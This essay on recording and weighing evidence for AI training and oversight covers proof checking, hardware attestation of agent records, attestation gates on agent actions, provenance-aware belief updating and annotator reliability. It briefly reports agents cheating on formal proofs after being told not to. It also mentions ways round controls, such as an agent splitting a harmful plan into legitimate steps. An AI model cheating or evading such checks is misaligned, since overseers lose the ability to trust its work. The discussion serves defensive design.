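The grades below "verified" are, in descending order, "supported", "plausible" and "speculative". The system can lower a grade, for instance because a source is stale, but no rule raises one. A conclusion therefore never ranks above its weakest premise, even when several steps separate them.

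The system answered all 120 test questions correctly when given formal goals that a pipeline of language models had prepared in advance. The same model with the same tools but no proof checking answered 114 correctly. Ren also replaced some table entries with false values to test whether a model would answer from the table or from memory. On two sets of 20 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools followed the table 16 and 18 times, while EG-VAR followed it every time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, followed the table every time with tools alone, so the kernel helped on this test with only one of the two models.

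The score of 120 out of 120 shows how well the system works once someone has stated the question correctly. When the language model had to write the formal goal itself, 84.2% of the answers were correct with Sonnet and 87.5% with Opus. Most of the rest were ambiguous questions, benchmark errors, abstentions or cases where the model gave up. The model misstated four questions with Sonnet (3.3%) and two with Opus (1.7%), too few to show that Opus is better at this. These errors matter most because the kernel cannot detect them. Ren also acknowledges that a wrong lift can certify a wrong claim. In these experiments, language models wrote the lifts within an auditing procedure.

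In this design, a database could supply a payload showing that a human judge chose answer a. The claim "this judge chose a" could then earn the grade "verified", but "a is the better answer" would require a lift from choices to quality, which would be true only as often as the judge is right.

The rule about the weakest premise is also a poor substitute for probability. Two independent judges with a likelihood ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16, but under Ren's rule no number of "supported" premises adds up to a "verified" conclusion. The rule also overrates long arguments. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely, all five hold only 59% of the time, yet the conclusion gets the same grade as a single premise. The grades record where a claim came from, which is useful to an auditor, but they do not measure how likely it is to be true.

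### Remote attestation for agents' records

EG-VAR assumes that the software creating the payloads is the software its operator claims to run. Sokolov (2026) addresses that assumption in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starting from signed records of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. The agent's own software writes these records, so an operator who secretly swapped the model could still produce a validly signed history. Sokolov compares the records to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and he wants to add the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder.

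He borrows the vocabulary of remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. In the IETF's scheme, a machine called the attester produces evidence about its own state. So that the machine does not assess itself, a separate verifier compares this evidence with reference values for a known good state and with the hardware maker's endorsements. A relying party then decides what to do with the result.

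In Sokolov's design a security chip measures the software that a machine loads, including the AI model, and signs the measurements. The signed statement also covers a hash of the agent's recorded outcome and a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The random number prevents the operator from presenting an old statement as new. Sokolov sorts the results into three categories:

- Attested: the measurements match the reference values.
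- Contested: the measurements are genuine but do not match, for example because a different model was running.
- Expired: the evidence is too old, or something it depends on has lapsed.

A separate verdict classifies an action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. Sokolov considers "authorised and contested" the most interesting combination, because the record appears sound but the hardware evidence contradicts it.

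He tried the design on an emulated chip:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| The measurement standing in for the model | Contested |
| An old signed statement answered a new random number | Expired |
| A forged outcome accompanied a genuine signed statement | Rejected |

This shows that the protocol works as designed, but it shows little about its security in practice, because the chip was software, the "model" was a stand-in value, and the test included only authorised actions. Sokolov acknowledges that hardware attestation shifts trust to the chip's maker and the independence of the verifier. "Attested" describes only the machine, so a harmful action by the expected model on the expected hardware would still count as attested. If a person approved the action, "authorised" means that the approval was valid under the policy. Neither verdict depends on whether that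 person had looked at what the agent was about to do.

### Independent attestations before an action

Institutions have long required evidence from several sources before letting powerful people take important actions. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug, for example, needs a patient record, a check for interactions and a valid licence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies the same arrangement to AI agents. An agent may plan as it likes, but it cannot carry out designated actions itself.

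To deploy new software, for example, the agent asks a central hub for a one-time identifier. It takes this to three services, which attest that the tests passed, that at least two people approved the code, and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. Each service signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy and refuses by default. The agent doesn't hold the services' keys, so it cannot forge a passing test result. It also cannot reuse an old approval, because each statement is tied to one request.

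The hub verifies that a service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true, so a compromised service could still let a bad deployment through. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. Anyone with the code can check two of the three attestations by rerunning the tests and the scan. The third records two approvals, which depend entirely on how carefully two people looked.

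Proofs can replace some attestations in such a system. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof to selected actions, showing that they satisfy a formal condition. Salfeld-Nebgen allows similar proofs for computations. An agent could prove that approved code calculated a dose, for instance, but the hub would still need a person or an instrument to attest to the patient's weight.

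### Three hard cases

A correct proof can fail to establish the intended claim if the formal statement does not express that claim. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems, and reports that contributors have fixed 291 that did not express what was intended. The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many mistakes remain. In at least 83% of the fixed errors, the informal statement was accurate and explicit but the Lean version did not match it. In other cases the original was at fault. Attempts to formalise one problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős revealed conditions missing from the published wording. The Lean version of another Erdős problem contained an unintended extra assumption, but the AI system that proved it happened not to use that assumption, so the proof still held for the intended statement.

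A formal proof can also confirm the conclusion of a longer argument without confirming its steps. *FaithSieve* (2026), which presents a method for grading mathematical proofs, gives the example of a proof that derives b from a and then c from b. A Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is valid. A developer who relied on it to reward sound reasoning would be rewarding a correct conclusion, whether or not the steps were valid.

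In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design based on passkeys, a person's approval covers a hash of one specific action, so no one can transfer it to another action. The signature establishes that the holder of the key approved that action, and it can be flawless even if the person took only three seconds to approve. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 12 words in that time. That may be enough for "send the usual invoice?" but not for a long list of files to delete.

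Suppose a reviewer approves every acceptable action. If she also catches 80% of the unacceptable ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5. If she clicks through and catches only 5%, the ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, and her approval is almost worthless as evidence. The signature is equally valid either way. (Whether it still gives the agent permission is a separate matter, which belongs with approvals and stop orders.)

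*Anumati* (2026), a proposal about consent in protocols for AI agents, makes the same point about terms and conditions. A timestamped acceptance proves that a party agreed, but not that the party understood. The paper suggests that agents can do better by recording, for every action, which clause of a policy they considered and how they reasoned. Its term for this, "proof of adherence", is too strong, because a reader can check that the record cites a clause, but the reasoning is the agent's own account. As *AI Identity* observes, provenance cannot prove why an agent acts as it does.

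When a person reports their own preference, there is no independent fact that an outsider could check directly. If someone says that they prefer the shorter of two answers, no proof could replace that statement. The statement can still be wrong, and the person's later choices would only add more fallible evidence. But when the judge exercises authority, as in a vote, little is left to verify once a signature and a register of voters show that an eligible person cast the vote.

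### Whether every proof rests on an attestation

The case of the wrong specification suggests a general objection to the distinction. A proof establishes a formal statement, but people care about an informal claim, so someone has to confirm that the statement expresses the claim. Proving that would require another specification of what the claim means, and someone would have to confirm that specification too. Every proof therefore ultimately depends on an attestation, and its support for the informal claim can be no stronger than that attestation.

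People who work with formal proofs accept the premises. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can easily define a statement called TheRiemannHypothesis that is not the Riemann hypothesis. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger "specification risk" and leave it to humans. According to Lean's reference manual, one of Lean's checks also assumes that the people who wrote the imported libraries are not "very cunningly malicious".

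But this doesn't make a proof just another attestation. Suppose a reader is 98% sure that a formal statement expresses the intended claim, and 70% sure that a long argument for the statement is sound. Without a machine check, the reader can be about 69% sure that the claim has been established (0.98 × 0.7). If the kernel accepts the proof, that rises to nearly 98%. The check removes almost all the doubt about the argument and leaves the 2% doubt about the statement, which is the doubt the objection identifies.

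The check also lets a reader judge whether the argument is valid without trusting its author. This matters when the author is an AI system under pressure to succeed. The Next Web reports that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 formal conjectures and found that 14% cheated after being told not to. Someone checking a finished proof doesn't need to know which agents were honest.

The part that people must still trust is usually much shorter than the proof, and people other than the author can examine it in advance. The Navier-Stokes formalisation used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, a project based largely at Google DeepMind, with changes only to technical details such as notation, so OpenAI did not write the target that its own proof had to meet. Rute (2025), writing on a Lean discussion forum, argued for agreed target statements of this kind. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures*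 test new definitions by proving simple facts about them, and automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the entries. If a prover disproves an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, the definition is probably wrong.

How much a proof reduces the need for trust depends on how much of the question can be stated formally. In the Navier-Stokes case, nearly all of it could be. If seven out of ten people call a joke offensive, a proof could confirm that the count was correct, but not that any of the ten had listened to the joke.

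## What the record of a judgement must contain

Unless somebody records it at the time, a developer cannot find out later whether judges heard the joke they rated, what question they were answering or whether they had conferred. The fields a record needs depend on how the judgement will be used later.

### Fields and their uses

To weight judges by their reliability, a developer has to know which verdicts came from the same person. A persistent code for each judge is enough, though some public preference datasets, such as Nvidia's HelpSteer2, lack one. The developer also needs each judge's vote. Suppose five independent judges, each right 80% of the time, decide whether a comment is toxic, starting from even odds. A vote of 3 to 2 for "toxic" makes the odds 4 to 1, while a vote of 5 to 0 makes them 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. A dataset that keeps only the majority label records both results as "toxic".

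To decide whether an old verdict applies to a new case, the developer needs the exact material the judge saw and the instructions the judge was given. Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Tallam recommends rechecking earlier batches if the developer then adds deadlines to the marking criteria. The developer can identify those batches if each record includes the version number of the instructions.

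The record must also list the options the judge was given, because they affect how strong the evidence from a choice is. Suppose a judge can't tell two answers apart in 40% of cases and is right 80% of the time in the rest. If the form has no tie option, the judge has to guess in those 40%, and the likelihood ratio of a choice falls from 4 to 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1. With a tie option, the guesses become ties and the remaining choices keep their ratio of 4.

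The record needs the date of the judgement so that the developer can discount it for its age. It also needs a link to every dataset, reward model and AI system that the developer has derived from the judgement, so that the judgement can be withdrawn. The developer must keep adding these links long after the judge has finished.

An invented record of a judgement on the South Africa question might look like this:

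| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | R-0412, paid annotator, no specialist knowledge | Weighting |
| Question and options | "Which answer is more accurate today?" A, B, no difference, cannot tell | Interpreting the vote |
| Instructions | Version 3.2 | Finding verdicts under rules that have since changed |
| Material | The user's question and the full text of both answers (A from Flan-T5-XXL, B from GPT-4), without the models' names | Comparing with a new case |
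| Vote | B, "much better" | Weighting |
| Reason | "Zuma left office in 2018" | Interpreting the vote |
| Seen before voting | No AI suggestion, no other judge's vote | Avoiding double counting |
| Aids | Web search, by the judge's own account | Avoiding double counting |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42 UTC, after 48 seconds | Discounting for age or haste |
| Derived from | Nothing (original judgement) | Avoiding double counting |
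| Used in | Preference dataset 7, reward model 12, assistant 4.1 | Revocation |
| Status | In force | Revocation |

A signature would protect these entries against later changes, but it could not supply a missing one.

A poor record of the same judgement might contain only a name, a click and a time:

*Maria Botha, B, 10:42*

This record does not identify B, so the click is not evidence for any particular claim. A developer can't tell whether Botha was judging accuracy or taste, whether she could have declared a tie, or whether a colleague's vote was already on her screen. The time has no date, so nobody can work out how old the judgement is. If she later asks to withdraw it, nobody can find the reward model trained on it. The record also gives her name, which the full one leaves out because the developer doesn't need it.

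Information common to thousands of judgements, such as the text of the instructions, the recruitment method and the rate of pay, belongs in the documentation of the whole dataset, and each record needs only a reference to it. Researchers have designed standard forms for this purpose, including data cards and evaluation sheets. But Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that authors complete these forms themselves and that peer reviewers rarely check them.

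### Counting the same evidence twice

If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time both say yes, the odds that it is true rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second judge copied the first, the second yes would have followed whether the claim was true or false, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. The votes are the same in both cases, so a developer can tell the cases apart only if the record includes what the second judge had seen.

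A language model faces the same problem when one observation reaches it as a quotation, a summary and a reply to that summary. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models to count observations instead of reports. Their test uses invented yes-or-no questions about matters such as the position of a valve. Each prompt gives the starting probability, every source's past successes and failures, and a series of reports. A report may introduce a new observation or relay an earlier one, and links show which earlier reports each one came from. Bayes' theorem then gives the exact correct probability.

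Their formula also covers a source that makes two separate observations. Suppose a source was right in 7 of 8 earlier trials. The formula puts its expected reliability at 80% and gives these results for two matching reports:

| Origin of the two reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources with the same track record | 16 | 94% |
| Two observations by one source | 12 | 92% |
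| One observation and a copy of it | 4 | 80% |

Two observations by one source count for less than 16 because both depend on the same uncertain reliability. If the source is worse than its track record suggests, both observations are weaker evidence. This is another reason to give each judge a persistent code.

Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In the ordinary kind, a model learned the correct probability for seven versions of each question. Their own method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), added six more versions and penalised the model for inconsistency between versions. The total penalty was

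task error + 4 × relay error + 2 × update error + order error

The relay error measures how far the model's estimate moves when a report adds no relevant evidence. Most of the comparisons used to calculate it involve relays. The update error measures whether a new observation shifts the estimate by the right amount, regardless of any earlier relays. The order error measures whether the estimate depends on the order of the reports.

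They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three times with each method. After eight relays that added nothing, ordinary training left Qwen's estimate an average of about 1.01 in log-odds from its starting point, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. With LQET the average shift was 0.09, enough to move it from 50% to only 52%. Phi's shift fell from 1.11 to 0.12. The error in responding to new observations also fell, by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi.

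A model could also resist relays by ignoring every report. Huang and colleagues tested for this with pairs of reports that had the same author and stated the same result, so only the supplied provenance showed whether a report was a copy or a new measurement. They scored how strongly a model distinguished the two, on a scale where 1 matches the exact calculation. With ordinary training, Qwen scored 0.03 and Phi scored 0.07, so they barely used the provenance. With LQET, they scored 0.78 and 0.77.

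LQET also reduced the errors caused by a simulated feedback loop in which a more confident model led more people to repeat its claim back to it. The reduction was 65% to 77% on Qwen and 79% to 91% on Phi. But the simulation had no human participants, and its formula for how often people would repeat a claim was an assumption.

These are strong results for a narrow task. The questions were artificial, both models were small, and LQET used 13 versions of each question while ordinary training used seven, so some of the gain may come from the extra material. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the links between reports were complete and correct. Their work therefore shows that a model can learn to use a record of provenance, but their method can't reconstruct a missing record.

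A model without such training may disregard information it can assess. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models could correctly reject a wrong answer when asked to check it, then adopt it anyway when solving the problem. They did so 93% to 100% of the time on one set of logic problems.

### Judges who see an AI's suggestion first

People can also copy labels from a machine. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York labels covered people's reasons for getting vaccinated, among other themes. Some workers saw only the excerpt. Others also saw labels suggested by an AI model, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt,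 and a label counted if at least three chose it.

Without suggestions, the New York workers' majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. When the form highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the five workers unanimously chose 38% of them, up from 8% without suggestions. A developer who used agreement among judges as a quality check would probably have taken the increase as an improvement.

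The suggestions also raised GPT-4's test score. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the workers' using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Individual findings changed too. The unaided workers labelled 4 excerpts as showing people who based their vaccine decision on data, while workers who had seen suggestions as plain text labelled 19 that way.

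Workers with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds per New York excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those without, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They did not fail the basic comprehension checks significantly more often, so simple inattention is an unlikely explanation.

Schroeder and colleagues can't tell whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because the task was subjective and had no answer key. Specialists might also resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do. Errors are easier to identify in translation, where Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* reports that raters produced better annotations when they started from those of a good AI system. Most raters removed the false error marks that the researchers had planted, but a minority kept about 80% of them. Suggestions can therefore help on average even if some judges mostly copy them.

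When a judge has seen an AI's suggestion, recording the suggestion is better than discarding the verdict. Suppose a judge adopts the suggestion half the time and otherwise decides independently with 80% reliability. If the AI suggests yes, the judge says yes with probability 0.9 when yes is correct and 0.6 when it is not. A yes verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, instead of the 4 it would have if the judge always decided independently. A no verdict keeps its ratio of 1/4, because under this assumption a judge who disagrees with the suggestion can't have copied it. A developer who doesn't know what the judge saw would give the agreements too much weight. It is cleanest to collect the judge's own verdict first, then show the suggestion and record any change.

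### Judges who use AI without saying so

A field for AI suggestions covers only those the developer chose to show, so it misses any AI that raters use on their own. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, Cox's outlet, 404 Media, had seen internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. One of the three said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of them, said it removes experts as soon as it confirms that they used AI.

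Undisclosed AI use is hard to detect. Under the company's guidelines, reviewers may not use detection software, because it is unreliable, and should consider the overall pattern, including repetitive wording and unusually fast work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist's interviews with other AI trainers, one of whom said that only the most careless get caught. All this evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how common undisclosed use is, but it comes from several people at different companies, and workers have little reason to invent their own misconduct.

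If ten contractors put the same question to the same chatbot and submit its answer, the developer has ten records but roughly one opinion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study of panels of AI graders, similarly concludes that correlated errors limit such panels and that a better way of combining votes doesn't remove the limit. A developer who wanted the contractors' judgements as a human check on AI graders would lose that check without noticing.

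Another contractor told 404 Media that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices have a likelihood ratio of 1. If someone picks the worse answer 80% of the time, the ratio is 1/4, so treating the choice as ordinary evidence moves the estimate the wrong way. Dismissing such a contractor prevents further bad verdicts but leaves the old ones in the training data. The developer can find those only if the record of each verdict includes the contractor's code and a link to whatever the verdict helped to train.

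### How many votes researchers collect and what they publish

Keeping every vote is of limited use if each item has only two or three. Most researchers use between one and five raters per item, according to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*. The study behind it, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to balance the number of items against the number of raters per item when the total number of ratings is fixed.

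The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes how researchers built a simulator that imitated human ratings in five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They used it to generate results for two models, one slightly worse by design, and checked which combinations of item count and raters per item reliably revealed the difference. About 1,000 ratings were often enough, generally with more than ten raters per item, but the best combination depended on the measure. Many items with a few raters each work best for scoring a model by how often it matches the majority vote, while fewer items with many more raters are better for measuring how opinion is distributed.

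That distinction probably explains an apparently contrary result. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable results than two ratings on each of n/2 documents. It tested only one and two ratings per document, and its purpose was to rank systems consistently, so it is weak evidence about how many judges are needed to describe a divided population.

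*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped the earlier study's assumption that ratings of different items are independent. One strict rater can lower the scores of hundreds of items, so 1,000 ratings from ten people contain less information than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people. The researchers used a dataset in which the same 123 people had rated 350 conversations for safety, and added random errors to one of two simulated models. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings compared by majority vote, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when it followed the same raters across conversations.

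In a second dataset, each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 comments. Allowing for these batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result by majority vote from 500 to 2,500. The simulations tested only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings, so the true increase may be less than fivefold. Making this correction requires knowing who rated which comments.

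Published research often lacks such details. Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers, from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, that used people to evaluate long AI-written text. They checked each paper for 20 items of information that another team would need to repeat the evaluation. The median paper reported 7, and none reported all 20. The number of judges appeared in 77% of papers, the judges' guidelines in about half, and a measure of agreement between judges in 46%. About 30% explained how disagreements were resolved, and 65% did not state where the judges were recruited.

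The scoring behind these figures was lenient, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, however brief. But a team may have kept details that it left out of its paper, and some items don't apply to every study. Mei and colleagues expect most papers to report 15 or 16 items. An older survey in *LongEval* (2023) found that 2 of 44 papers on summarising long texts had released their raw human evaluations.

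Summary figures are a poor substitute for the individual answers. Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph to show that a good description can be short. The paragraph reports their coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section reports it as 81%. A reader would need the individual answers to recalculate the agreement and find out which figure is right.

### Logging and oversight under EU law

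The EU's AI Act will require some records, mainly for AI systems in use. Under Article 12, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and monitor its performance. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

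Among high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the labelling experiment illustrates. For remote biometric identification, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as law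 enforcement and border control. If two verifiers are each right 80% of the time, their agreement is right about 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when one copies the other.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

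The Act requires much less for training judgements. A high-risk system's technical documentation must describe the dataset's labelling procedures where relevant, but it need not record each vote. A developer could comply with Articles 12 and 14 and still be unable to identify which judge preferred which answer.

### The case against rich records

Recording exactly what a judge saw can mean storing somebody else's private conversation. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal details. A Russian-language account of the investigation, The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, adds that reviewers don't see users' names and that OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information. The company admits that the filter can miss unusual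 identifiers and ambiguous references. Any details it misses remain exposed for as long as a developer keeps the material.

A developer can reduce the exposure of users' conversations by keeping them in a separate, restricted store and putting only a hash in the judgement's record. If a user has a conversation erased, the hash remains, but nobody can reread the text to see whether the verdict applies to a new case. The developer should then give the judgement less weight or delete it. It would be hard to defend keeping a user's conversation against their wishes in order to interpret someone else's judgement.

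Judges have privacy interests too. A persistent code links all of a judge's verdicts, and a few hundred ratings of political jokes or hate speech could reveal a good deal about that person's politics. Removing the name helps only partly, since age, occupation and country may identify someone in a small group. The company that pays the judges could keep the list that connects codes to people, so that the AI developer sees only codes. Somebody has to keep that list, because without it nobody could find a verdict that a judge wants to withdraw.

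Monitoring is the most intrusive way to add detail to a record. One worker in the New Scientist interviews, who was promoted to catching colleagues using AI, described software that took screenshots at random moments. The screenshots could show open browser tabs and even the names of desktop folders. They can expose a worker's private life and still miss a chatbot used on a phone. Monitoring may also distort the data, because a judge whose company penalises fast answers can click at once and wait before submitting.

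Extra fields also cost money. Software can fill in the date, the version of the instructions and the options for almost nothing, but a person has to spend time writing a reason. International Business Times reports pay of more than $50 an hour for some of this work. At $50 an hour, an extra 30 seconds for a written reason costs about 42 cents a judgement, or roughly $4,200 for 10,000 judgements. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that researchers revising a model quickly may reasonably put speed before documentation, but ask them to be open about that choice.

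The objections are strongest against screenshots, names and indefinite storage of conversations, and weak against most of the fields in the example record, which software can add automatically and which reveal little about anyone. A developer could ask judges to give reasons for a random sample of judgements, such as 5%, and for cases where judges disagree. Planting a few wrong AI suggestions, as the translation researchers did, would identify judges who copy them, so nobody would need to look at a worker's screen.

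## Weighing judges by their estimated reliability

Even with a complete record, a developer still has to decide how much each judge's verdict should count. Suppose four judges compare answers A and B, and the developer knows how reliable they are. One is right 90% of the time and chooses A. The other three are each right 60% of the time and choose B. Starting from even odds, the first verdict multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Each of the others divides them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or 3.375 in total. The final odds are 9 to 3.375, so A has a 73% probability of being better even though most of the judges chose B. At least six of the weaker judges would have to choose B to outweigh the stronger one.

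Logarithms turn this calculation into a weighted vote:

weight of a judge = ln(reliability / (1 − reliability))

The 90% judge has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% judge has a weight of 0.41. A judge who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that judge's vote counts towards the other answer.

The calculation assumes that the judges err independently, meaning that once we know which answer is better, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If the three weaker judges had conferred and voted as a bloc, their votes would divide the odds by 1.5 only once, and A would have an 86% probability of being the better answer. Judges can also make the same mistake without conferring, for instance when a fluent but false answer fools all of them.

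The result also depends on how well the developer knows the judges' reliabilities. Suppose the 90% estimate for the first judge comes from nine correct answers to ten test questions. If every reliability seemed equally likely before the test, the judge's expected reliability is (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 83%. The likelihood ratio of the judge's vote is then 5 instead of 9, and the probability of A falls from 73% to 60%.

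### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers use judges mostly where they lack the correct answers, so they can't count each judge's mistakes. Many measure agreement instead, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose 95% of comments are harmless, and two judges with independent errors are each right 90% of the time. The judges agree on 82% of the comments. Two people who handed out the same mix of labels at random would agree on 76%, so a standard score that adjusts for chance gives these two accurate judges only 0.25 out of 1. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, put the score in a similar example slightly below zero, but their arithmetic treats 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. Their general point, that accurate judges can score low, still holds. They also note that two judges who make the same mistake agree perfectly.

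*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the problem in medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Its method estimates the true answers and the judges' error rates together. It describes each judge by a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true answer and one column for each possible verdict. Each entry is the probability that the judge gives that verdict when that answer is true.

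A confusion matrix holds more information than a single reliability score. A cautious judge might flag 95% of toxic comments but also 40% of harmless ones. Her "toxic" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, so it is weak evidence. Her "harmless" verdict favours harmlessness by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12 to 1, because she rarely lets a toxic comment through. A judge who calls 90% of comments harmless regardless of their content has a matrix with two identical rows, so the method gives that judge's votes no influence.

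The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm finds the matrices as follows:

1. Start with a rough probability for each possible answer to each item, usually the share of judges who chose it.
2. In the maximisation step, treat those probabilities as if they were fractions of an item, and count how often each judge gave each verdict for each true answer. The counts supply the confusion matrices and the overall frequency of each answer.
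3. In the expectation step, use Bayes' theorem with those matrices and frequencies to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the recorded votes at least as probable as they were before, although the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Here is one round for three judges and six comments:

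| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Probability of "toxic" at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | toxic | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | toxic | toxic | fine | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | toxic | toxic | fine | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | fine | fine | toxic | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | fine | fine | fine | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | toxic | fine | fine | 33% | 29% |

The starting probabilities add up to three toxic comments and three harmless ones. Ana called comments 1, 2, 3 and 6 toxic. These contain 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 of the three toxic comments, so the maximisation step estimates that she flags 89% of toxic comments. They also contain 0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 of the three harmless ones, so it estimates that she flags 44% of those. The same counts for the other judges give:

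| Judge | Flags toxic comments | Flags harmless comments | Likelihood ratio of "toxic" | Likelihood ratio of "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 89% | 44% | 2 | 1/5 |
| Ben | 78% | 22% | 3.5 | 2/7 |
| Cleo | 44% | 22% | 2 | 5/7 |

In the expectation step, the odds that comment 6 is toxic are 2 × 2/7 × 5/7, or about 0.41, a probability of 29%. For comment 4 they are 1/5 × 2/7 × 2, or about 0.11, a probability of 10%. Both comments had one "toxic" vote out of three, but their probabilities now differ because Ana rarely misses a toxic comment, so her "fine" on comment 4 is stronger evidence than Cleo's "fine" on comment 6.

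If the developer continues, the probability that comment 6 is toxic stays below 50% for about ten rounds and then climbs towards 100%. Ana's estimated reliability ends up at exactly 100%, so her vote overrules the other two. The algorithm settles on Ana because the 18 votes are about 20% more probable if she is infallible than if Ben is, but that difference is far too small to justify certainty. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that the EM algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper.

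Their remedy is to start each judge with imaginary earlier ratings. By default, their software adds about eight for each possible true answer, 60% of them correct. Adding these to the first round would lower Ana's estimated rate of catching toxic comments from 89% to 68%, and no number of real ratings could then raise it to exactly 100%. A related method, partial pooling, estimates the typical error rates of the whole group and moves each judge's estimated rates towards them, most strongly for judges with few ratings.

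The probability that an item belongs to a category depends on how common the category is, as well as on how reliable the judges are. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three judges put an item in category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11%. The third judge is much more reliable than the other two, which would bring the probability down to 34% if the categories were equally common. It falls further, to 11%, because only 20% of items belong to category 1. A developer who takes such frequencies from one dataset and applies them to a different mix of comments will get the wrong probabilities.

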